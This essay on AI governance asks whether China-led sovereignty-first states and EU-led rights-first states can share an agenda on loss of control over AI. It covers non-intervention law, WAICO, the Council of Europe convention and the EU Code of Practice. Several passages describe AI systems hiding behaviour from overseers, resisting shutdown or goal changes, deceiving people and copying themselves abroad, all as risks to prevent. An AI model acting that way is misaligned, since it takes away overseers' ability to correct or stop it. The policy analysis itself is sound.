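# Loss of control over AI as a shared agenda for sovereignty-first and rights-first states

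## The two blocs, the danger and the rule of non-interference

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, worried about something similar, and governments have discussed it at international summits since 2023, though they disagree about how to govern AI. One group of states, with China as the leading case, holds that each government chooses its own AI rules and that others may not interfere. Another, led by the European Union and the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation of 46 countries), holds that AI rules must protect individual rights and that other states may legitimately ask whether they do. Whether the two groups can act together against loss of control depends largely on how they describe the danger and on what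 counts as interference, a word that lawyers and diplomats use in different senses.

### What loss of control means

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, gives one of the most widely supported definitions of loss of control. The definition covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The scenarios vary in severity. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. China and the European Union both nominated experts to the panel that advised on the review. This is weak evidence that both groups of states could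 accept the definition, because the panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

Such a scenario needs three conditions, according to Bengio and colleagues. The AI system must have the necessary capabilities, such as hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and withstanding attempts to shut it down. It must also have a propensity to use them against people's intentions. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computing and permission to run code or move money. The propensity can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, a mismatch researchers call misalignment.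 The worry is that a far more capable misaligned system would provide false information or resist shutdown, because correction would stop it from reaching its goal.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but at levels too low for it to occur. By August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) could cite newer research on control-undermining behaviour and on highly autonomous agents in cyber operations. It still described the evidence as concerning component capabilities, which is not enough to show that any current system could cause full loss of control.

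Loss of control is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems, ordinary malfunctions and misuse. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer puts it in a brief, the system has malfunctioned, but people can correct the brief and stop using the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues also class loss of control as a malfunction, but one in which people can no longer step in, or can do so only by accepting enormous losses. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's aims. For example, a criminal who has an AI model write code for a break-in controls the model throughout.

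Misuse can also lead to loss of control, however. Someone could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that AI systems ought to be free of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems as another possible cause. It also includes passive loss of control, in which people cede control to AI. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, and concentrate on the active form.

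Active loss of control concerns how a machine behaves, while passive loss of control concerns how far a society hands its administration or economy over to machines. Governments tend to regard the latter as their own business, so a definition of loss of control that includes the passive form is likely to be harder to reconcile with non-interference. National policy texts also use other variants of the definition.

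### Two groups of states, loosely drawn

Sovereignty-first and rights-first are tendencies, and no state fits either label perfectly. China and Russia are typical sovereignty-first states, while France, Germany and the other members of the European Union are typical rights-first states.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, is a well-known source for this sort of division. Her book *Digital Empires*, as summarised by Columbia News, distinguishes American market-driven, Chinese state-driven and European rights-driven models of regulating technology. Her essay *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the more consequential choice is now between the European and Chinese models, and that the United States is left to join forces with Europe or accept China's growing influence.

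Bradford's categories describe how a government regulates technology, mostly at home, while "sovereignty-first" and "rights-first" describe what it will accept from abroad. A government's approach to regulation usually fits with what it will accept from abroad, but it need not. Huq (2025) questions whether ideas about regulation explain states' behaviour as well as Bradford's picture of three empires implies, and affirms only the state-driven model of the three. That picture also omits countries such as Brazil and India, which have their own regulatory approaches and do not clearly belong to either bloc.

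Rights-first states guard their sovereignty too, and can do so in language that might well be mistaken for Beijing's. In August 2025 the US ambassador in Paris, Charles Kushner, wrote to President Emmanuel Macron alleging that France was doing too little against antisemitism. The French government summoned him, and in a reply titled *United States* the Foreign Ministry called the allegations unacceptable and said they contravened the duty not to interfere in the internal affairs of states.

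The United States now fits neither group. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected global governance of AI and warned against sacrificing "national self-determination" to international efforts. This is close to sovereignty-first language. But the "real AI sovereignty" he recommended to other countries means owning and using the best available technology, which he said is American, and he described full technological self-sufficiency as unrealistic for any country. He also wanted American law to prevent censorship, which is a rights concern, though one for American legislators to settle. At the same summit, the United States signed the Delhi Declaration alongside China and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, so its objection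 to global governance does not stop it from signing some joint texts.

### What the legal rule forbids

In law, non-interference, which legal texts usually call non-intervention, is the rule that states may not coerce one another in matters each is free to decide. It has two foundations in *Chapter I* of the 1945 UN Charter. Article 2(1) bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 2(7) denies the UN any authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures against threats to peace. The chapter also lists the promotion of human rights among the UN's purposes, so both sovereignty-first and rights-first states can cite it.

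Governments like to cite Article 2(7), but it binds only the organs of the UN, as the international lawyer Kunig (2008) explains in *Intervention, Prohibition of*. Between states, non-interference is a rule of customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. The UN General Assembly spelled out the rule in the Friendly Relations Declaration (*Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee*, 1970). Under the declaration, no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights, and every state may choose its own political, economic, social and cultural system. States also have a duty to co-operate whatever the differences between their systems, including in promoting respect for human rights.

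The International Court of Justice turned this language into a test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). An intervention is unlawful if it bears on a matter that a state may decide freely and if it uses coercion, which the judges called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. The Court found that the United States had clearly breached the rule by financing, training and arming the contras, rebels who aimed to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The United States had also stopped its economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo, but the Court could not regard these measures as a breach. Coercion is evidently hard to establish where no force is involved, though exactly how hard remains unsettled. Kunig treats sanctions and embargoes as borderline cases, which depend on the motive, the intensity of the pressure and the result.

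Two invented cases show how the test would apply to AI. Suppose one government publishes a finding that a company in another country released a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without testing whether people could shut it down. The finding may embarrass the other government, but the rule does not forbid it because it forces nobody to do anything. Now suppose the first government arms a group to wreck the company's data centres until the other government changes its licensing law. This is unlawful because it coerces the other government in a domestic matter.

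Legal authorities support the first half of this fairly strongly. Kunig holds that the rule does not prohibit criticism of another state's internal politics if facts support it. The Institut de Droit International's *The Protection of Human Rights and the Principle of Non-intervention* (1989) goes further on human rights. It states that purely verbal expressions of disapproval are lawful "in all circumstances", and that a state that violates rights cannot escape responsibility by calling the matter domestic. The Institut is a learned society whose resolutions are not binding, though they carry weight among lawyers.

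Treaties are not coercion either, so long as a state joins them freely. The International Court of Justice found no obstacle to a state binding itself even on something as domestic as holding free elections. The judges reasoned that a state's sovereignty includes the power to accept limits on it. Once a state has accepted such a limit, the matter is no longer purely domestic. The Court also found no rule limiting a state's level of armaments other than those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. By analogy, and leaving aside the general duty to prevent harm across borders, a state that has signed nothing on AI has no specific obligation to hold back its AI development because its neighbours fear it.

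All of this is open to dispute. Tesón (1987) argued from the rights side that the Court got the law on human rights and domestic jurisdiction wrong, and that its approach embodied "a backward view of international law and justice". *The Principle of Non-Intervention* (2009) quotes the lawyer Gerhard Hafner as saying that hardly any expression in international law is as "vague, blurred, controversial and disputed" as intervention.

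### What diplomats mean by interference

Diplomats often use the word "interference" more broadly, to include criticism. Chinese officials routinely describe criticism over Xinjiang and Hong Kong as interference. This broader sense has had some support at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a declaration against "intervention and interference" in 1981. Kunig gives the declaration little weight as law, because it passed against the will of many states and its broad definition does not reflect general opinion.

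France's quarrel with the American ambassador falls somewhere between the two senses. The ministry invoked the 1961 Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations, which requires diplomats not to interfere in their host country's internal affairs. An ambassador may therefore break a rule by sending a letter that would have been unobjectionable from a newspaper or parliament at home. But during a second dispute, in February 2026, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot used the wide diplomatic sense, though he serves a rights-first government, and objected to interference by foreign countries in general. PBS's *France says ministers will no longer meet with U.S. ambassador* quotes him as saying France did not accept that they could "invite themselves" into the national political debate.

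The wide sense of interference may well be the one that limits cooperation on AI. An international panel that named a particular laboratory as unsafe would not coerce anybody, but the laboratory's government could still denounce the panel for interference and walk out, without needing a court to agree. A lawful proposal can therefore still fail, and a government's political tolerance for outside comment is harder to predict than its legal position.

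### Wording, undertaking and checking

States can agree about loss of control at three levels. They can agree on a description of the danger, on a promise to do something or refrain from it, and on a way to check whether each state keeps its promise, which arms-control specialists call verification. A government may readily accept a description, hesitate over a promise and refuse verification.

States reached all three in protecting the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), governments recognised that human activity could damage the layer and described the harm that might follow. In the Montreal Protocol two years later, they promised to cut production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China, the United States and every member of the European Union have joined. Each government reports its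 annual figures to a secretariat. This checking is fairly light, since foreign inspectors have no standing right to visit factories, and each government consented to it on joining.

Whether a state has only stated an intention or has legally bound itself can matter a great deal. In 1979 Nicaragua's incoming government told the Organization of American States, a regional body, that it planned to hold free elections. The International Court of Justice read this as a political pledge with no legal force, and added that even if the promise had been binding, it would have been for the organisation to monitor, not the United States. Nicaragua had, however, ratified human rights treaties, so monitoring of human rights followed the procedures in those treaties. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited at the government's invitation and compiled two reports. A state may always form its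 own opinion of another's conduct, but a right to enter and inspect requires the consent of the state being inspected.

It also matters who is agreeing. Track I talks are official talks between governments, Track II talks are unofficial talks among experts from rival states, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders. Scientists at a Track II meeting can agree on wording and work out how checking might be done, but they cannot make commitments on behalf of a state.

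## The sovereignty-first case: human control among equal states

Sovereignty-first states, like rights-first states, begin their case on AI with human control. They argue that people must keep AI under control and that each government should ensure this through its own laws. They want issues that require joint decisions settled at the United Nations, where every country has a seat. They link development to security because a country that cannot build or run AI is poorly placed to govern it. They also hold that no state may use safety as a reason to hold others back. China has set out this position in speeches and diplomatic papers since 2023, and its core has changed little.

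### From the Security Council to the Action Plan

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, warned that the technology could turn into "a runaway wild horse" (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023). He wanted AI systems tested throughout their lives so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", and he asked leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. His concern with being able to stop a system is fairly close to the international definition of loss of control, which also depends on whether people can still step in.

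Right after the line about the horse, Zhang said that countries should be free to govern AI in ways that suit their national conditions, stage of development and culture. He supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He also accused "a certain developed country", evidently the United States, of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological development of others. The American delegation, by contrast, warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*.

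Three months later, the Chinese government put the position into a standard form in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Under one clause, anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This is interference in the broad diplomatic sense, because disinformation need not coerce a government.

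Both clauses are about what outsiders do with AI inside a country. Neither bars one government from asking another whether a laboratory can shut down its own model, though a government that already treats criticism as interference could stretch the clauses to forbid such a question.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use ...". It opposed ideological blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It made the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control, and said they should build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It did not specify who would do the reviewing, but given the rest of the text, it most likely meant the developer's own government. The initiative also covers privacy and discrimination,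 and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but it gives no state a role in holding another to these rights.

Chinese leaders have argued that the danger comes partly from competition between states. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He offered to discuss robust rules within the UN. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants international limits on advanced AI and so has a reason to collect encouraging passages. Still, Ding's remark is evidence that the sovereignty-first case has room for mutual restraint. If competition makes every country less careful, a government can want rules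 for all without accepting outside supervision of its own laboratories.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is more practical and gives most of its space to development. Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points, which also cover areas such as industry, data centres, shared data and energy. On safety, the ministry proposed risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats and preparations for emergencies. It named the UN as the main channel for digital governance and listed respect for national sovereignty among the plan's principles.

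The plan uses the term "controllability" (可控, *kekong*) and does not mention loss of control. In Chinese policy, the term can mean human control of AI, but also political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. Citing the plan as evidence of concern about runaway AI therefore relies on only one of these meanings.

In the plan's point on help for developing countries, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggested "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". This small proposal could matter more for cooperation than the plan's general principles. Mutual recognition usually means that one country accepts the results of tests carried out in another. For this to work, each country needs to know roughly how the other does its tests, which is a modest form of checking that requires no foreign inspectors.

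### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

President Xi Jinping gave the position its most authoritative statement on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four recommendations to other countries, on open innovation, security, cultural diversity and global governance. Under security, he asked them to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险), a Chinese distinction between risks arising in the AI system itself and those arising from its use. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control".

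In his next sentence, Xi said that countries should also "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and oppose placing one country's security above that of others. He returned to the danger only near the end, after a list of Chinese offers to developing countries, when he said that "we" must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Arcesati in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy. In January he had raised loss of control in a closed session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati is not sure that Xi means the same thing by the term as AI safety researchers do. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi made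 the risks the second of his four points, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it only dutifully.

*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary of the speech that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, includes the sentences on human control and on overstretching national security but omits the one on forestalling loss of control. The omission may mean little, since the ministry was shortening a long speech and cut most of the closing passage. But it does suggest that officials regarded "under human control" as the established formula and had not yet given "loss of control" the same standing.

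The two halves of the security passage seem to conflict. If advanced AI could escape control, slowing its spread looks like a sensible precaution, and export controls on advanced chips do slow it. The background to Xi's complaint is that American-led restrictions have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology, and Beijing has long objected to them as an abuse of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

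This makes the two halves of Xi's position easier to reconcile. He asks every government to prevent accidents at home and to share the means of doing so, and he denies that any government may protect itself by keeping others weak. An official who holds this view could add that an AI accident in a poorly equipped country also endangers its neighbours, so withholding technology may not make anyone safer. This argument is reasonable for testing tools and monitoring equipment, but much less convincing for the very large clusters of chips used to train frontier models, because a country without such clusters cannot use them to train a dangerous model.

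Xi offered no test for telling an honest safety restriction from a pretext. An agenda that China could share would probably have to cover what each state does at home, such as testing models before release, and leave out what states withhold from one another. Xi also wanted the global framework to be "consensus-based", which in diplomacy normally means that any participant can block it.

The conference also produced a chair's statement, which is more specific about AI systems than Xi was. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the full text. The statement calls on the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, build guardrails into large language models and deploy frontier models safely. It also says that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, should have defined decision-making authority,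 limits on their behaviour and mechanisms for tracing their actions. All of these measures would help against loss of control as the international definition describes it. But a chair's statement records the host's view of a meeting and is not binding, and this one leaves each government to decide what counts as a guardrail.

### WAICO

The day before the speech, 29 states signed the treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The founding members include China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China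 Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 states. None is a member of the European Union, but Serbia and Georgia belong to the Council of Europe, so the two groups of states overlap.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed the treaty article by article (2026). The treaty gives WAICO four purposes. The first three are to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, and to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it. The fourth, which covers safety only in general terms, is to address the risks of AI collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

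Under the treaty, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, build skills, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, support open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions involves testing frontier models, investigating accidents or inspecting laboratories. The treaty also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so a military system that escaped control would fall outside its remit.

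WAICO has only two organs, a Council of member states and a Secretariat. The Council needs a two-thirds quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 of those 25 could carry a decision. The rules that Magliveras describes give China no veto. But the treaty comes into force after three ratifications, so the organisation could begin work with only three members. A member may leave at a year's notice.

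It is less clear whether the Council could ever bind its members on safety. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but that would be a large step for an organisation whose listed functions mostly concern coordination. A working group on safety is a more likely first step, since the Council may set up subsidiary bodies as it sees fit. The group could agree on how to describe loss of control, and perhaps on how to test for it.

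WAICO is somewhat at odds with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, describes it as an independent body outside the UN system. China responds that WAICO supports the UN's work, and the treaty does make convergence with UN processes one of WAICO's functions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency, but it was reporting a public speech, so there is little reason to doubt the quotation.

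### The initiative on AI agents

On the day of Xi's speech, China's internet regulator and other organisations proposed an international initiative on AI agents. Agents are a hard case for the sovereignty-first view because it is not obvious which country's laws should keep them under control. A company can build an agent in one country, a customer can run it from a second, and it can act on computers in a third.

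The initiative, which is non-binding, tries to deal with this through common technical standards. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, a summary from a civil society project on digital governance, the sponsors want shared ways to identify agents, shared rules for how agents communicate, and infrastructure that does not tie users to a single company. They also want safeguards on the design, deployment and operation of agents.

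It also has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan of DigiChina, the Stanford project that hosted the forum on Xi's speech, points out. Countries would probably share standards for recognising agents, while each decides what agents may do on its territory. Shared standards would help with loss of control. If an agent began copying itself to servers abroad, the other country would first need to know what it was and who had released it. A common identification system could provide this without any country commenting on another's laws, though it would fail if the agent could remove or forge its identification.

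### Is the position wider than China?

Other governments share the sovereignty part of the case. In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared that global AI governance must operate under "national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter", respect sovereignty and serve development. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) describes a close resemblance between their statement and Beijing's 2023 text. But Brazil and India do not simply follow Beijing. India is not on the list of WAICO signatories and has joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

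It is harder to show that these governments share the concern about loss of control. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, summarises the BRICS statement as having four pillars: multilateralism centred on the UN, market regulation and fair access to technology, fairness and sustainable development, and ethical, trustworthy AI. Human control would fit under the last, but the leaders did not make it a separate pillar. Their guidelines also cover only non-military AI, as Moyo (2025) reported for the African technology site ITWeb.

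Russia's support for China's institutional plans is easy to document, but its interest in loss of control is not. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, signed the WAICO treaty for Russia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025), a report on the BRICS summit by the Russian state agency TASS, led with a system that serves every country and mentioned risks only in general terms. The RCC, a post-Soviet communications body to which Russia belongs, welcomed WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It listed access to technology, common standards and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, but did not mention systems escaping control. These sources are thin evidence of the Kremlin's views, enough to show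 that Russia backs equal status in AI governance but not enough to count it as a partner on loss of control.

Developing countries rank their priorities differently. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, and its recurring themes were the AI gap between rich and poor countries, skills and infrastructure, human rights, and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. CADE does not list loss of control among them. A government with few data centres is more likely to suffer from being left out of AI than from a failure in its own laboratories, and Costigan argues that this is why China's offer of protection from exclusion carries weight in such countries.

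The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also spoke at the Shanghai conference. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participating leaders acknowledged that AI poses potential risks and praised China's commitment to "controllability", though the wording may be the ministry's own. If the account is accurate, they endorsed the general idea of control without describing what losing it would involve.

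Many sovereignty-first states agree on who should govern AI, but few have said much about loss of control, and China has spoken about it far more plainly than its partners. This could make an agreement easier, because governments that have not taken a position on the danger would not have to reverse one. Many of them might follow China if it asked them to, though they would probably expect concessions on access to technology in return.

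### Does equality favour the strongest member?

Critics object that equal sovereignty benefits the strongest member most. Most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities, and SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, leaves open whether the organisation will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A country that runs Chinese models on Chinese equipment has a legal right to govern them as it likes but may have little practical ability to find out whether they are safe. Costigan adds that China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes less credible as its economic power grows, and she doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences. Others go further and treat the whole policy as a bid for advantage.

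In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a reply from the Chinese side. Yao agrees that a few countries and companies hold an overwhelming lead in computing power, data, models and talent, and sees this as the reason to build capacity elsewhere. Yao argues that developing countries need the ability "to choose, apply and govern AI on their own terms", and that ready-made products are no substitute for it. Xi's promise of 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years is a small contribution to this. Chinese open-source models may be a larger one, since a country can run and study them itself.

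The second part of the reply is that weak states do worse without formal equality. A small country has one vote in WAICO and none in a foreign laboratory or an invitation-only club. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai when he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

The reply addresses the complaint about membership fairly well, but loss of control less well. Kenya and China have an equal right to refuse questions about frontier laboratories, but only China has such laboratories. The right therefore protects the country where an accident could start, but not the other countries it might affect. Training Kenyan engineers would help Kenya examine the models it imports, but not those a foreign company is still developing. For those, Kenya would need China to accept a duty to share what it knows about dangerous behaviour. China could do so without giving up its sovereignty,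 since a state may always bind itself by consent, but none of its proposals so far includes such a duty.

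## The rights-first case: control that answers to people

The sovereignty-first case is mostly about which government should control AI, while rights-first states and campaigners care more about whether ordinary people can hold those in control to account. Suppose two governments each run a powerful AI system that officials can shut down at any time. In the first country, a woman whom the system has wrongly flagged for welfare fraud can see why, complain and go to court. In the second, the police use the system to find people who criticise the government online, and nobody can challenge them. Both governments control their AI, but on the rights-first view only the first has a kind of control worth having.

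An agreement that covered only human control would treat these two countries alike. It could even make life worse in the second, because a promise to keep AI safe would give the government a new and respectable reason to watch what people do with it. Rights-first states and campaigners therefore tend to distrust safety agreements that don't mention rights. They have some grounds for this in Chinese usage, where "controllability" can mean political control as well as human control of a machine.

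### Is loss of control a rights matter?

Some who hold the rights-first view treat loss of control as a threat to rights in itself, and would negotiate about it. The right most obviously at stake is the right to life. In its General Comment No. 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life. This duty would arguably apply if a government had good reason to think a laboratory was about to release a system nobody could stop, although the Committee did not have runaway AI in mind.

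Human agency also links rights to control over AI. The Council of Europe (2024) states in the explanatory report on its AI convention that individuals need "control over the use and impact of artificial intelligence technologies in their lives". This is more demanding than control by an official or an engineer. The Council also bases democracy on people's capacity to form opinions and to affect decisions made on their behalf. An AI system that nobody could correct would leave everyone, including officials, unable to affect those decisions.

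If control means that people can influence decisions about their own lives, a society loses some of it whenever it hands welfare or policing to machines without any means of appeal. That is close to passive loss of control. Rights-first states that care about the danger for this reason are therefore drawn towards the form of it that sovereignty-first states would least like to discuss, which is awkward for a shared agenda.

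Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, holds this first view. In her State of the Union address of September 2023, she quoted a warning from researchers and company heads that AI might cause human extinction. She proposed an international expert body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to support a coordinated global response.

Other rights-first critics think that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, argued this in a March 2023 statement on an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said that these harms come from the companies that build and deploy AI, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In October 2023, more than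 100 organisations and individuals, many of them trade unionists and rights campaigners, wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI.

It is hard to say how much of this diversion happens. A two-day summit has a limited agenda, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased hiring software. Legislation is less constrained. The EU covers discrimination, manipulation and loss of control in the same body of law, and there is little sign that one crowded out the others. The transparency and accountability that critics demand would also help with loss of control, since outsiders cannot judge whether a company can shut down its model if the company tells them nothing.

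A different objection is that governments must not set rights aside to reach an agreement, however serious the danger. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2023) took a similar position while the Council of Europe was negotiating its convention. It was writing about national security exemptions, not extinction, but the principle applies to both. ECNL argued that human rights treaties already let governments restrict many rights for security reasons, as long as the restriction is clear in law, necessary and proportionate. Governments therefore do not need a blanket exception.

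This principle can lead to two negotiating positions. The modest position requires only that a safety agreement not authorise or excuse rights violations. The stricter position rules out any agreement unless the other side also makes commitments on rights. China could probably accept the modest position, but the stricter one would most likely end the negotiation.

### The Council of Europe convention

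The rights-first position already has a treaty, a framework convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. The treaty's preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship. China would find it difficult to sign a treaty with that language without inviting questions about Xinjiang.

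Parties must ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions. Most of the more specific duties concern accountability. If an AI system may significantly affect someone's rights, the state must ensure that the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. States must also assess and reduce risks, including by requiring tests before first use where appropriate. They must consider whether to ban or suspend uses they judge incompatible with rights.

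Oversight is mostly domestic. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the convention provides for no foreign inspectors. The convention therefore limits a state's sovereignty less than its reputation might suggest. But the conference can restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over serious violations, and WAICO's treaty does not similarly emphasize how members treat their own people.

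The convention's substantive articles do not mention loss of control, though the drafters named the Bletchley summit declaration among their inspirations. The duties on oversight, reliability and testing would help to prevent it. But the convention generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, and a frontier model could escape control during training or internal testing. The exemption ends if testing could interfere with human rights. One could argue that testing a model capable of escaping meets this condition, but no court or conference has yet considered the point. The exemption does not affect the parties' duty to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research, which is the closest the convention comes to requiring states to warn each other about a dangerous experiment.

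Few governments have bound themselves to any of this. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, and only the European Union had ratified the convention. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are, such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

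The signatories also include Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States, though the United States is unlikely to ratify the convention soon, given Kratsios's rejection of global governance. Georgia has signed both this convention and the WAICO treaty, which shows that a government can formally belong to both camps, at least while neither treaty requires much of it.

### What the EU requires of developers

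The EU's AI Act is a law in force and has much more to do with frontier models. It requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a legal term for serious large-scale risks specific to such models, including risks to safety and fundamental rights. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The code's drafters included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international scientific review of AI safety, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

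Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code, while Meta refused and complained of "legal uncertainties". The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to Zhang Jun's wish for a stop button. They list deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes.

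A developer first works out scenarios in which its model might escape control and tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies. It then sets measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, at least one of them above the level the model has reached. The developer uses these tiers and a safety margin to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must stop developing, selling or using the model, as the case requires, until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must normally give the European AI Office, the Commission's regulator, a report that justifies its decision and contains at least five random samples from each relevant test.

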